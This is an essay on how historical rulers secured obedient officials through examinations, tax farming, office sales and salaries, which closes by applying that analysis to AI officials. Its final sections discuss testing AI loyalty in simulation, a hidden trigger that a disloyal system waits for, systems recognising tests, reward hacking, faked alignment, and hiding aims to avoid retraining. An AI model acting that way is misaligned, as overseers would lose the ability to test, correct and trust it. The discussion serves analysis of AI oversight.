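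The stronger argument is that years of study changed the candidates. Boys began memorising the classics in childhood, and a young man from a wealthy family was supposed to know the Four Books and one of the five classics by the time he came of age. Elman argues that this memorisation continually reinforced the view that officials were servants of the dynasty. Candidates who failed had much of the same training, so it could have affected far more people than the few who won posts. But Elman also writes that talented young men who had to choose between their careers and their ideals usually chose their careers, and he warns against treating the standards of weary examiners as a coherent attempt to impose orthodoxy.

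Corruption continued despite the training, and many Qing magistrates took in far more than their legal income. Degree-holders even corrupted the award of degrees. In 1781 the emperor had 56 officials in Gansu province executed in a scandal over the sale of degrees.

The same education could produce very different officials. Yan Song passed the highest examination in 1505, became grand secretary under the Jiajing emperor and acquired a lasting reputation for corruption. Yang Jisheng, who passed it in 1547, drafted a memorial calling for Yan's removal. Li writes in *Yang Jisheng’s draft memorial for impeaching Yan Song* that Yang later recalled his wife suggesting he dedicate himself to the state by getting rid of the evil minister. Yan stayed in power, and the government executed Yang in 1555.

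These cases cannot show whether the training raised v on average. Officials might have stolen even more without it, and Yang might have been stubborn whatever his education. A good test would compare trained and untrained officials with the same pay, supervision and prospects. The closest evidence comes from Qing counties, where magistrates with higher degrees had fewer misconduct cases among their subordinates, but this could reflect either better values or greater ability.

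### Fang Xiaoru and the usurper

Instilled values can also make an official disobey. In the compliance condition, v measures his reluctance to disobey, but it is negative if he has firm principles and thinks an order is wrong. Suppose he has nothing to gain by refusing an order and would certainly lose 1,000 taels. If he would rather lose 1,500 taels than carry it out, v is −1,500, the right-hand side of the condition is −500, and he refuses.

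In 1402 the Prince of Yan, an uncle of the Jianwen emperor, captured Nanjing after a civil war and took the throne as the Yongle emperor. Jianwen disappeared, and may have died in a palace fire. The new emperor wanted Fang Xiaoru, a renowned scholar who had advised Jianwen, to continue serving the dynasty. According to Tsai's *Perpetual Happiness*, Fang insisted that Jianwen's son should rule instead, and Yongle replied that the succession was his family's affair. When Yongle reportedly ordered Fang to draft the announcement of his accession, Fang threw the brush and paper to the ground and said he would rather die.

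Yongle had Fang dismembered. World History Encyclopedia's *Yongle Emperor* adds that he executed Fang's known associates in the government and his relatives "to the tenth degree". Even so severe a penalty did not get Yongle his announcement.

From Jianwen's point of view, Fang's training had worked perfectly. Tsai explains that loyal officials thought a man could no more change sovereigns than a widow could remarry. This principle protects a ruler who already holds the throne, because a usurper will struggle to find officials. But it did not save Jianwen, because one of his own generals opened a gate to the attackers. Once Yongle was emperor, the loyalty that the dynasty valued most in its officials gave him a reason not to trust them. Most of the 29 officials he had said he would pardon and keep in office eventually perished.

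Fang had reached the court through his reputation and recommendations rather than the higher examinations. Men who had excelled in those examinations responded differently to Yongle's advance. Hu Guang placed first in the palace examination of 1400 and Wang Gen second. According to the dynasty's official history, Wang poisoned himself as Yongle's army closed in. Hu went over to the new emperor, became a grand secretary, and later led the compilation of the official commentaries that candidates studied.

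### Hai Rui and the duty to criticise

An official could also oppose a legitimate ruler out of loyalty. Confucian teaching required ministers to remonstrate, that is, to criticise a ruler's mistakes openly. According to the *Classic of Filial Piety*, an emperor with seven ministers willing to argue with him would keep his empire even if he lacked virtue. Censors were formally responsible for criticising the ruler, but other officials could feel the same obligation.

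Hai Rui had failed the higher examination and held only a provincial degree. The Chinese Text Project records that he did not get his first post until 1553, when he was 39. In 1565, as a junior secretary in the Ministry of Revenue, he sent the Jiajing emperor a memorial accusing him of neglecting the government. The emperor had spent years on Daoist rituals and elixirs of immortality, and rarely held audiences. Officials often objected to particular decisions, but Samurai Archives' *Jiajing Emperor* describes Hai's attack on decades of the emperor's behaviour as unprecedented.

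According to Sinica's *This Week in China's History*, Hai believed he was obliged to hold the emperor to the duties of his role. The story that he brought his own coffin to court is probably apocryphal. He was sentenced to death, but the emperor died in early 1567, before the execution, and the next government released him and gave him another post. He later made powerful landowners return land they had taken illegally, and their hostility helped force him to retire.

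A critic like Hai is valuable to a ruler because his advice is dangerous to give. An honest official and an ambitious one may both praise the emperor, but an official who only wants promotion has little reason to risk execution by criticizing him. This reasoning is weaker if courage brings fame. People set up shrines to Hai while he was still alive, so a man who cared about his reputation might also have found criticism worth the danger.

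Moral certainty could also make officials hard to govern with. In the 1620s, scholars associated with the Donglin Academy opposed the eunuch Wei Zhongxian, who had many of them killed. The historian Dardess describes their protest as so vehement that they would not negotiate or compromise, although it won the dead lasting honour.

Emperors only partly controlled the standards by which such men judged them. Elman stresses that scholars had helped formulate the classical orthodoxy and believed the dynasty had to live up to it to be legitimate. An emperor could choose the texts and appoint the examiners, but he could not remove every passage about bad rulers without discrediting the tradition that justified his own rule.

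### The hope of passing

Examinations could tie families to the dynasty even if the training changed nobody's values, because only the dynasty could award the degrees they had invested in. To spread the opportunities, the court set aside 40 per cent of the highest degrees in 1425 for northerners, who did worse than candidates from the richer south. Sng's draft cites the historian Naito Konan's view that usurpation became extremely rare from the Song onwards, as the examinations weakened the aristocracy. But Song and later rulers also took other measures against rival centres of power, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the examinations contributed.

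Emperors worried that men who failed the examinations would rebel. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping rebellion of 1850–1864, had repeatedly failed the licensing examination. But most failed candidates could still try again or hope that their sons would do better. The court ended those hopes in September 1905, when it abruptly abolished the examinations to push families towards modern schools.

Bai and Jia (2016) used the abolition to study the effect of losing this chance. The government assigned each county and prefecture a fixed number of licentiate places. It seldom revised these numbers, and over 70 per cent of them were 8, 12, 15 or 20. The odds of becoming a licentiate could therefore differ considerably between prefectures in the same province. The paper's 2015 draft covers 262 prefectures and 1,277 people who joined major revolutionary organisations between 1900 and 1906. Bai and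 Jia compared how participation in these organisations changed after abolition in prefectures with more and fewer places per head. Permanent differences between prefectures cancel out in this comparison.

A one-standard-deviation increase in quotas per head, or roughly twice as many places, raised the probability that a prefecture supplied a recorded revolutionary by 7.7 percentage points, which is 48 per cent of the average probability. The gap had not been growing before September 1905. In 1911, when uprisings brought down the dynasty, the same difference in quotas was associated with a five-percentage-point higher chance of an early uprising, about a third of the average. Quotas did not predict where the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901 broke out, so prefectures with many places do not seem to have been more rebellious in general.

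The main data cover little more than a year after abolition. Sun Yat-sen and his allies also founded the largest revolutionary organisation, the Chinese Revolutionary Alliance, in Tokyo only weeks before the examinations ended. Its recruiting would explain the result only if it recruited more heavily in prefectures with high quotas. Bai and Jia partly address this possibility by showing that places that sent more students abroad produced more revolutionaries, but this effect was no larger after 1905 than before.

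The study provides fairly strong evidence that examinations gave people a stake in the regime. It tests the effect of moral training less directly. If the classics had made candidates deeply loyal to the dynasty, we might expect the prefectures with the most places to have been slow to revolt. But these prefectures also lost the most, and that loss could have outweighed any loyalty the training had produced. Some scholars may even have stopped being loyal because the dynasty had abandoned the classics.

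Hope of promotion may also have restrained local elites from stealing. Before 1905, they collected surtaxes to pay for local services, and a man caught in corruption could lose his candidacy for a higher degree. *The Making of Bad Gentry* (2022) treats the loss of candidacy as a penalty that disappeared with the examinations. If a licentiate had a 1 in 100 chance of a provincial degree worth 20,000 taels to him, abolishing the examinations reduced L in the compliance condition by 200 taels.

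The study finds more protests against local elites in prefectures where people had had better prospects of advancement. This too is evidence about the effect of people's stake in the examination system, rather than the values it taught. Protests are an imperfect measure of corruption, because the late Qing reforms also brought new taxes for schools and police, and people could resent those taxes even when the collectors were honest.

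### Governors with friends in London

The British Empire offers a better test of selection for ability. Until 1930, the Secretary of State for the Colonies appointed colonial governors at his own discretion. A reform that year introduced open recruitment and had an independent board oversee appointments. *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2018) compares governors' careers and performance before and after the change.

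Xu's 2017 draft covers 456 governors in 70 colonies from 1854 to 1966. He counted a governor as connected to the minister if they shared ancestry, belonged to the same group, such as the aristocracy, or had attended the same elite school or university. Ministers served about three years on average, while governors were appointed for six. A governor could therefore gain or lose a connection to the minister while in office, which let Xu compare the same governor under different ministers.

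Before 1930, a governor's salary was 10 per cent higher when he was connected, because he moved to better-paid colonies. He also raised 4 per cent less revenue a year than he did in the same post without a connection. Most of the shortfall was in customs revenue, and connected governors granted more exemptions from trade taxes. These differences disappeared after the reform.

This comparison follows the same man, so it mainly tests incentives. His ability stayed the same when a friend took office, but he may have expected the friend to overlook poor results, which would reduce L. To test selection, Xu used the six-year terms to predict when connected men would receive appointments for reasons unrelated to the colony. Before the reform, each extra year under a connected appointee reduced revenue growth over the appointment by 13 percentage points. This suggests ministers also chose less suitable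 men when they could favour their friends.

Lower revenue is not always bad for a colony, since tax exemptions may benefit merchants and consumers. But Xu also found more reported unrest under connected governors, who were less likely to receive public honours. The reform coincided with the start of the Great Depression, but this could explain the result only if the Depression affected connected and unconnected governors differently. The study does not test whether examinations instil values or give local elites a stake. In theory, patronage could have let a minister appoint people he trusted and knew to be able, but Xu's results suggest that favouritism outweighed this advantage among colonial governors.

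## Tax farming, sale of offices and official pay

Colonial governors with friends in London raised less revenue but still drew their full salaries. Many earlier rulers avoided this problem by letting tax collectors keep part of what they raised, or everything above a fixed sum. Others sold the posts, and a few tried paying officials so well that they would fear losing their jobs.

### Wage, share or rent

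Suppose a district yields 100 in taxes if the official takes care, for instance by updating the land register and lending seed after a bad harvest, and 70 if he doesn't. Care takes money and effort worth 10 to him. On a flat wage of 20, he is left with 10 if he takes care and 20 if he doesn't, so he has no reason to take care. If he receives a share of the revenue instead, he needs at least a third, because care adds 30 to the yield and he must get back the 10 he puts in. If he instead pays the state a fixed rent of 60 and keeps the rest, he nets 30 with care and 10 without. Economists call someone who keeps what is left after a fixed payment the residual claimant.

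If an official kept a third of a yield of 100, the ruler would get about 67, more than the fixed rent of 60, but only if he knew the true yield. An official who collected 100 and reported 70 could keep the other 30. The ruler can collect a fixed rent without auditing anyone, which made tax farming attractive in distant provinces. The tax farmer still has a reason to hide his profits, because the ruler may raise the rent next time. He also carries the risk, and loses 10 if drought cuts the yield to 50. This means only rich men can bid, and a few rich men can easily agree to keep the rent low.

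Now suppose the lease lasts one year, and the farmer can take 130 by seizing seed and livestock, which leaves only 50 to collect next year. He nets 70 instead of 30, and the next bidder will offer no more than 50. A longer lease encourages restraint if the farmer can't abandon it after the first year, just as a longer term could encourage restraint in a Roman governor.

### The General Farm

French kings leased out the collection of many indirect taxes, including the salt tax, customs duties and taxes on drink. From 1726 a company of forty financiers, the General Farm, normally held the lease for six years at a time. Partners often stayed for several leases, so they had reason to train clerks and keep good accounts.

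They also had reason to enforce the taxes harshly. In much of northern France, households had to buy a minimum amount of heavily taxed salt, while people in neighbouring Brittany were exempt and paid far less for salt. The Farm's armed guards searched houses and travellers for smuggled salt. Stopping smugglers raised the partners' profits, but the crown bore much of the resentment.

The king could also take back what the financiers had earned. The crown occasionally set up special tribunals to punish them for profiteering, and the last of these, in 1716–17, fined more than 4,000 people. Financiers who expect this will offer less for a lease. In the example above, a farmer with a secure lease pays 60 and nets 30. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the king will seize his profit, he needs a profit of 50 to expect 30, so he offers only 40. The king loses 20 a year in rent and gets back an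 average of 20 in seizures, so he gains nothing. If financiers dislike risk, they will offer even less, and he will be worse off.

In *Fiscal Crisis and Institutional Change in the Ottoman Empire and France* (2009), the economic historians Eliana Balla and Noel Johnson argue that French tax farmers managed to organise themselves and restrain the king. The crown relied on them for loans as well as taxes, so if it cheated one of them, it could lose credit from all of them. In 1780 the finance minister Jacques Necker gave the crown a share of the profits of the tax farmers' company, the General Farm, above a set level and moved the drink taxes to a separate company of managers. The revolutionaries abolished the Farm in 1791. In 1794 they executed 28 of its former members, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier.

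### Ottoman leases for life

The Ottoman treasury usually leased tax farms for one to three years, and could cancel a lease early if somebody offered more. In 1695, during a long war with the Habsburgs and their allies, it began to sell leases for life. The government blamed short-term collectors for ruining the peasants and expected lifelong holders to protect them. It also needed cash, and buyers of life leases paid a large sum at the start and smaller sums each year.

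That cash came at the expense of future revenue. Suppose a holder collects 90 a year after expenses and owes the treasury a fixed 40 of it. He might pay 250 upfront for the right to keep the other 50 each year. If his income later doubles to 180, the treasury still gets 40 and he keeps 140.

Many holders lived in Istanbul and sublet their tax farms to local collectors for a few years at a time. The collectors who dealt with the peasants were then on short leases again, and had to pay the holder as well as the treasury. A careful holder might choose a moderate collector, but he had to watch him from a distance, as the sultan would have. Balla and Johnson add that Ottoman tax farmers found it much harder than French ones to organise against their ruler.

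In 1839 the Ottoman government announced the end of tax farming and soon sent out salaried collectors. Revenue fell short, and within about three years the government was leasing taxes again. The example predicts this result for a flat wage. But the new collectors also lacked local knowledge, and local notables resisted them, so their pay was probably not the only reason they failed.

### Judgeships as family property

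French kings also sold offices, including most judgeships. If the buyer's income from the post was a salary, the sale was much like a loan. A man who paid 20,000 livres for a post with a salary of 1,000 was in effect lending to the king at 5 per cent. From 1604, an officeholder could pay a yearly tax of one-sixtieth of his post's assessed value for the right to leave the post to his heirs. This created hereditary officials, which other rulers had tried to avoid by appointing eunuchs and celibate clergy.

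Montesquieu preferred selling offices to appointing favourites, as Guardado (2025) notes in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on Spanish office-selling. Jeremy Bentham thought buyers would take better care of their posts, provided they received salaries rather than fees. Many French judges, however, took fees from litigants, so they could profit from long cases.

The price of an office could in theory serve as a bond against misconduct. But a king who could keep the money from a dismissed official would be tempted to accuse innocent men. If he had to refund it, he might not be able to afford to dismiss anyone. In 1771 Chancellor Maupeou exiled the judges of the Parlement of Paris, the most important royal court, for obstructing the crown. He replaced them with salaried judges and promised to compensate the owners of the abolished posts. Louis XVI restored the old court in 1774.

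Ownership protected officeholders only partly. The crown created duplicate posts, so that two men had to share the work and fees of one. It also sometimes made officeholders lend it more money in return for higher salaries. Guardado cites historians who think office-selling also drew money away from productive uses and left the French crown with fewer ways to deal with financial crises.

### Governorships for sale in Peru

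Spain had long sold minor posts in its American colonies. In the 1670s it also began to sell posts with judicial and executive power, mainly to pay for wars in Europe, and by 1751 it had sold more than 2,600. In Peru, about 83 per cent of provincial governors between 1673 and 1752 had bought their posts, according to *Development for sale* (Guardado, 2017).

A governor collected taxes and judged disputes. He could also force Indigenous people to buy mules, cloth and iron from him at inflated prices, a practice known as the *repartimiento*. *Office-Selling, Corruption, and Long-Term Development in Peru* (Guardado 2018) uses the prices of governorships as evidence of what buyers expected to make. The study's *Online Appendix* (2018) lists 518 prices. The average price was 5,337 pesos, and the average salary was 1,142 pesos a year. A buyer who served the usual five years would earn 5,710 pesos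 in salary, slightly more than he had paid, and he still had to cover his voyage and any interest on borrowed money.

Historians estimate that a governor could make 60,000 to 150,000 pesos, which is 11 to 28 times the average price of a post. If so, competition should have pushed prices much higher. The estimates may be too high, or they may leave out the cost of the goods and the risk of dying before the profits came in. The crown may also have sold many posts without much competition.

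High prices alone don't show that the crown was choosing worse men, so Guardado compared wartime with peacetime, reasoning that a king desperate for money would be less selective. If the crown had kept corrupt buyers out in peacetime, wartime prices should have risen most in the provinces where forced sales were most profitable. Guardado reports that prices there rose by about 16 per cent relative to other provinces, or roughly 850 pesos at the average price. A wartime boom in Peru is an unlikely explanation, because silver output and inflation there did not change noticeably during these wars.

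The buyers also had different backgrounds from the governors whom the crown appointed without payment. In the *Online Appendix*, appointed governors were about 30 percentage points more likely than buyers to have had a military career and about 13 points more likely to be noble, though the difference in nobility is less certain. In wartime, men of lower status were especially likely to buy the most profitable provinces. Guardado argues that they had less reputation to lose and less hope of another royal post, which would make L smaller in the compliance condition. But low status is only a rough sign of dishonesty.

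The figures for forced sales also come from an official list of 1754, after the crown had stopped selling posts, so the buyers' behaviour could have influenced them. Guardado checked the figures against letters that priests in the Cusco region wrote to the king in 1689–90. Provinces with more complaints in these letters had quotas about 40 per cent higher in 1754. The check is reassuring but covers only 14 provinces.

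In provinces where the price of offices rose most in wartime, people rebelled against their governors more often, relative to other provinces, while offices were being sold than immediately afterwards. Across Peru, however, such rebellions rose from 0.38 per province in 1708–51 to 1.13 in 1752–80, after the sales had ended. One reason may be that the crown had sold many posts years in advance, so buyers were still governing in the 1770s. Another may be that it had legalised forced sales of goods by then. The provinces where prices rose most have lower household consumption and less schooling today. The economic gap was already visible in 1827, but later events may also have contributed to today's differences, and the study compares fewer than 50 provinces.

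Evidence from Mexico also suggests that buyers were paying for the chance to profit from their power. Garfias and Sellars find in *Epidemics, Rent Extraction, and the Value of Holding Office* that epidemics made most posts less valuable. But buyers offered more after an outbreak for posts in places where a public granary regulated the grain market. Historical evidence suggests that officials there could manipulate food prices during a crisis.

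To dismiss dishonest governors, the crown would have had to refund the money they had paid for their posts, which it was reluctant to do. It could also ignore much of the harm, because colonial treasuries paid to suppress the rebellions. However, prices did respond to some oversight. *Corruption and the Value of Public Office* (Guardado 2018) finds that they changed with the membership of the high courts that supervised governors.

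Selling offices does not necessarily bring in worse officials. Guardado cites a study of nineteenth-century China that found little difference between men who bought their offices and men who passed the examinations. She thinks sales do less harm when an office offers few chances for profit, or when the people who can afford to buy it are also better educated.

### Silver to nourish honesty

In the 1720s the Yongzheng emperor tried to make Chinese officials honest by paying them much more. He spent part of a newly legalized land-tax surcharge on salary supplements called *yanglian*, or "silver to nourish honesty".

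High pay deters theft only if the official expects to keep receiving it. Suppose a magistrate without scruples can steal 1,500 taels and has a 25% chance of getting caught. He expects to serve five more years and would have no income if dismissed. On a salary of 45 taels a year, dismissal would cost him 225 taels, so his expected loss is only about 56 and he steals. With a supplement of 1,200 taels a year, dismissal would cost him 6,225 and his expected loss is about 1,556, so he stays honest. But if he thinks his superiors will take half of every future supplement, his expected loss falls to about 806 and he steals again.

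Madeleine Zelin's *The Magistrate's Tael* (1984) is the main study of the reform. The policy at first increased local revenue and reduced corruption, but it fell apart under the next emperor, Qianlong. Ma and Rubin (2018), in *The Paradox of Power*, draw on Zelin's study to explain why. Qianlong worried about raising the official tax burden. More importantly, when money was short, senior officials increasingly took control of funds meant for the counties. Magistrates then began to collect unofficial fees again, because their superiors could not take money they did not know about. Some clerks kept a second set of accounts in secret code. Many officials even resisted having their supplements raised.

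The seventeenth-century scholar Huang Zongxi had seen the same thing happen to earlier reforms. Governments repeatedly merged informal fees into the official tax and promised to charge nothing further, but new fees soon appeared on top of the higher tax. The promises failed because nobody could hold governments to them. In Yongzheng's case, rising prices might have forced magistrates to find extra money even if their superiors had left the funds alone.

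### A ruler who prefers not to know

Ma and Rubin model this inability to keep promises. A ruler first sets the tax he wants and the wage the collector may openly keep, and decides whether to pay for monitoring. The collector then decides whether to serve and how much to take, including any extra taxes he keeps off the books. Finally, the ruler decides whether to dismiss him and seize his money, which he does only if he can seize more than finding a replacement would cost.

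Suppose, with invented numbers, that dismissing a collector costs the ruler 20 and the collector could earn 50 elsewhere. An absolute ruler who monitors can see all the collector's money and will seize it if it exceeds the 20 that dismissal costs. He may promise a wage of 60, but once the collector has the money, the ruler gains 40 by breaking his promise. The collector expects this and refuses to serve, so even free monitoring leaves the ruler with no revenue.

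A ruler who does not monitor the collector can seize only the wage he knows about. He sets that wage at 10, which is not worth seizing, and the collector takes another 70 off the books. If peasants will revolt when they lose more than 140 in total, the collector's total of 80 leaves room for a tax of only 60.

A ruler bound by law can do better. He cannot seize the collector's legal wage, although he can still seize illegal takings. He pays a wage of 30 and monitors the collector, who can still safely take another 20. Together, these give the collector just enough to stay. The ruler can now set the tax at 90. Even if monitoring costs 15, he has 75 left, more than the absolute ruler's 60.

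*The paradox of power* (Ma and Rubin, 2019) calls weak administration a "conscious choice" for an absolute ruler. In Sng's explanation of low taxes, by contrast, an emperor would watch his officials more closely if distance did not make it so hard. The 2017 draft of *The paradox of power* points out that Sng's explanation leaves out the ruler's inability to keep promises.

Qing behaviour in emergencies supports part of the argument. To pay for wars and the suppression of rebellions, the court cut official salaries, took revenue that counties normally kept, and demanded contributions from the rich. In 1712 Kangxi promised not to raise taxes as the population grew, and the government stopped making new surveys of land and people. Ma and Rubin think it deliberately avoided learning how much there was to tax.

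But Kangxi also asked trusted officials for secret reports on their colleagues, so he did not want to be ignorant of everything they did. Officials could also lose their hidden wealth. In 1799, days after Qianlong died, his successor arrested the late emperor's favourite, Heshen, and confiscated his enormous fortune. Yongzheng's success also counts against the model, since he was an absolute ruler who did pay much higher salaries for a time. The model is more convincing as an explanation of why the supplements did not last than as an argument that the court could never have tried them.

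The comparison with Europe also gives mixed support to Ma and Rubin's theory. They convert taxes per person into days of an unskilled worker's wages. In the second half of the eighteenth century, the figure was 1.3 days in China, 2.0 in the Ottoman Empire, 12.6 in England and 22.8 in the Dutch Republic, which fits the theory. But absolutist France collected 11.4 days' wages, almost as much as England, perhaps because the French crown depended on organised financiers who could restrain it even without a constitution.

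The English crown replaced its excise farmers with salaried officials in 1683. Ma and Rubin argue that England could rely on well-paid, closely monitored excise officers after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 because its rulers could no longer confiscate the officers' wealth. The revolution may have helped the system grow, but it cannot have caused the original change, which came five years earlier.

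Their other example is the Chinese Maritime Customs, which the British official Robert Hart ran for much of the late nineteenth century. Its staff had good salaries and secure jobs, other officials could not seize its revenue, and corruption was low. High pay could therefore work in China when it was protected, but foreign powers supplied much of that protection. Cargo at a few ports is also easier to check than harvests in more than a thousand counties.

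### Revenue at the expense of justice

Even a reliable reward can make an official worse at his job. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider an agent with several duties, only some of which the principal can measure. If the duties compete for his time, rewarding the measured ones draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose a magistrate works ten hours a day. On a flat wage he spends five hours collecting taxes, worth 4 taels an hour to the ruler, and five hearing lawsuits, worth 6 an hour because settling disputes prevents feuds. His work is worth 50 taels a day. The ruler then offers him a tenth of the revenue, so he spends all ten hours on taxes. Revenue doubles from 20 to 40, and the policy looks like a success from the capital, but the value of his work has fallen from 50 to 40. Developers of AI systems have a similar problem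 with reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what they wanted.

Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus, even when the employer can measure part of the work accurately. The argument assumes that the official will do some work without a bonus, out of habit, duty or fear of dismissal. If he would do no work without one, a bonus for revenue at least gets the taxes collected.

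A ruler can also separate tax collection from judging, and pay collectors by results and judges by salary. The General Farm came closer to this than the Peruvian governorships did, because its partners were not also the ordinary judges of the provinces they taxed. In Peru, the governor who sold a villager a mule might also be the judge who heard his complaint about the price.

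## Why copied AI officials might be more obedient than human ones

A government with one reliable AI official, meaning an AI system that exercises delegated public authority, could make a thousand nearly identical ones, which no ruler could do with an honest magistrate. The model behind a present-day chatbot is a very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training, and anyone with those numbers and enough computers can run as many copies as they like. If the first copy has the aims the government wants, the others start out with them too.

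### A company staffed by copies

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, follows this idea to its conclusion in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines a Google in which AI can do practically anything a human can. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, have replaced the company's 30,000 middle managers, and they plan every product, review every code change and handle all negotiations. Patel claims that such a company has no principal-agent problem, because every employee works only for its profits and has the judgement to see what matters most.

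Copying would also help information reach the top. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, now relies on filtered reports and dashboards. In the company Patel imagines, a central AI sends out specialised copies and later absorbs what they have learned. The Qing emperors had governors send them reports in locked boxes for a similar purpose, but the governors had reasons to mislead them.

Patel is only 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and he warns in a footnote of a worse conflict between the AI managers and the shareholders. He also thinks any large organisation needs an outside test of its plans, which companies get from profits and losses. A tax office has no such test, so it could collect more each year while ruining the peasants, and its copied officials might all agree that it was doing well.

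Whether copies cooperate depends on what they want. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) points out that copies of a human brain could come into conflict, since each might pursue its own happiness. Two identical magistrates who both want to be rich would compete for the same bribe. Copies work together if they all want a full treasury, but they could be just as united in pursuing something the ruler never asked for.

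### Testing, resetting and voting

Finnveden and colleagues argue that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could feasibly pursue fixed aims for millions of years, though they don't argue that this is likely. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They assume that developers have already solved the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the intended aims. A limited solution might be enough, because the systems need only human-level ability and a government without serious rivals could use slow, expensive methods.

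Developers can test an AI official's loyalty in simulation, whereas an emperor could not stage a rebellion to see which governors would join it. They can put a copy of the official through thousands of invented crises, including some in which treason seems advantageous, and then employ a copy that remembers none of them. If the testers are at least as capable as the system, they should notice any flaw that would reveal to it that it is being tested.

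Testers cannot stage every situation, though. Some develop over years and would cost too much to simulate. Others are easy to recognise but very hard to fake. For example, a disloyal system could behave perfectly until someone showed it the prime factors of a particular huge number, which its testers have no practical way of finding. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system whenever something so unusual appears, and examining its internal computations for signs of what it is trying to do.

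An AI official that passes its tests may still change as it learns on the job. To undo such changes, the government can return it to an earlier, tested state as often as it likes. For work that requires a long memory, a second system that knows less about the case can check for dangerous actions. For an important decision, the government can start several fresh copies, brief each one differently and have them compare their conclusions.

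Copies of an AI official can also vote on decisions. Suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question wrongly. If the errors are independent, the majority of five copies will be wrong only about 0.9 per cent of the time. But if a shared training fault makes all five wrong in the same cases, the majority will still be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Finnveden and colleagues propose voting as a remedy for random drift and suggest giving the copies slightly different backgrounds, but this would do little to correct a fault that all the copies started with.

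If these methods worked, they would protect a ruler from palace guards like the janissaries. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime whose soldiers and security forces were aligned AI systems would no longer face coups by its essential supporters.

Such stability could have serious drawbacks. A government that feared drift enough could keep its officials away from any argument or information that made copies disagree, or even halt technological progress so that nothing new came up. Its officials would stay loyal partly because they never had to think about anything unfamiliar.

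### The compliance condition for an AI official

The compliance condition, g ≤ pL + v, describes human officials. Applying it to AI officials is only an analogy, but it helps show which of the old methods would still work.

An AI official has no sons to enrich, no home county and no use for an estate, so it lacks the most familiar gains from disobeying. But its total gain from disobeying, g, is not zero if training has left it with an aim that conflicts with its orders, such as scoring well on whatever its developers measure.

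The chance of detection, p, may be higher for AI officials because computers can log every document an official reads and every action it takes. An auditor can also run the same case again with one detail changed, such as the landowner's name, and see whether the decision changes. No Han inspector could test a magistrate this way. But somebody still has to read the logs, recognise the offence and act on it.

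It is hard to say what L would be for an AI official, which doesn't have the income and standing that a dismissed magistrate lost. The government could delete or retrain it, but that would be a loss only to a system that wants to keep pursuing its current aims. It would be worrying if the threat worked, because such a system would also have a reason to hide those aims from anyone who might change them.

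If L is zero, pL is zero even when detection is certain, and the condition shrinks to

g ≤ v

Perfect surveillance would then deter nothing, but it would still be useful because developers who find a fault can correct it in every copy. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, observes that overturning one biased official's decision on appeal does little to improve a system with thousands of officials, while a court-ordered change to an algorithm affects every case the algorithm handles. Suppose 1,000 human judges each decide 1,000 claims a year, and one of them wrongly rejects a tenth of his claims. Correcting him prevents 100 errors a year. If copies of one model decide all million claims and share his fault, correcting it prevents 100,000. However, the copies make 100,000 errors a year until someone notices the fault.

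Obedience therefore depends mostly on v, the official's own reluctance to disobey, which training has to supply. Caputo argues that training acts on an AI system's objectives more directly than pay, promotion and discipline act on a person's. It is also more direct than a Confucian education, because developers can alter the system itself and then watch how it behaves, while examiners could judge candidates only by their essays. But the methods are unreliable. Caputo mentions systems that exploit flaws in how developers score them, learn an aim that matches the intended one only during training, or pretend to share their trainers' aims. In practice, AI agents already depart from their instructions.

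### Old devices and new ones

Most of the historical devices have a rough counterpart for AI officials.

| Historical device | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Officials without heirs | A system with no family or property | Eunuchs had ordinary human wants; training may leave a system with aims nobody expected |
| Boys raised in the ruler's household | Training by a developer | Recruits differed from one another; copies share the same faults |
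| Rotation and bans on serving at home | Resetting a system to an earlier state | A transferred official kept his experience; a reset removes acquired ties and acquired local knowledge together |
| Inspectors | Logs, and AI systems that supervise others | An inspector needed a bribe to stay silent; a supervising copy may simply have the same blind spot |
| Hostages | A threat to delete or retrain the system | It may not care, and nobody else need suffer |
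| Examinations | Simulated tests | Tests show behaviour and not just knowledge, but a system may recognise them |
| Salaries and shares of revenue | Rewards during training | An official spent his pay; a training reward changes the system itself |

Suppose an AI official has learned over two years that one landowner understates his harvests, but has also got into the habit of believing another who flatters it. Resetting the official would erase the useful suspicion along with the bad habit. The government could save notes for the next copy, but these might include the second landowner's claims. Whoever chose what went into the notes would also have some of the power that Qing clerks had over each new magistrate. Briefing several copies in different ways would help, unless all the briefings came from the same bad file.

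### When local knowledge can travel

A government may not need to keep this knowledge with the local official. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning could not work well because much of the necessary knowledge was scattered among local people who could not pass it all on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask who should make decisions if AI can record that knowledge and send it elsewhere.

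One example is a café chain in which each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. She has more reason to do this if she owns the café, because she would still have it if talks with headquarters about sharing the profits failed. The chain does best when she owns the café if nobody else can hold her local knowledge, but if AI makes that knowledge transferable, headquarters can own all the cafés and coordinate them.

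Headquarters must also be able to use what it receives. Suppose it has N branches but can process information about only K of them. Let λ be the number by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. Let α be the value of that effort when she works alone, as a share of its value when she works with headquarters but without coordination between branches. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

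λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 branches and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 20 branches needs λ to be above about 6. If AI lets it handle all 100, anything above about 1.2 is enough.

The same reasoning applies to the surcharges that Qing magistrates added to the land tax. With reliable records of local delivery costs, Beijing could have set a fair rate for each county. Any magistrate, human or AI, would then have had less discretion to abuse, and so less chance to act against Beijing's wishes. With those records, direct rule from the capital would also have wasted less local knowledge.

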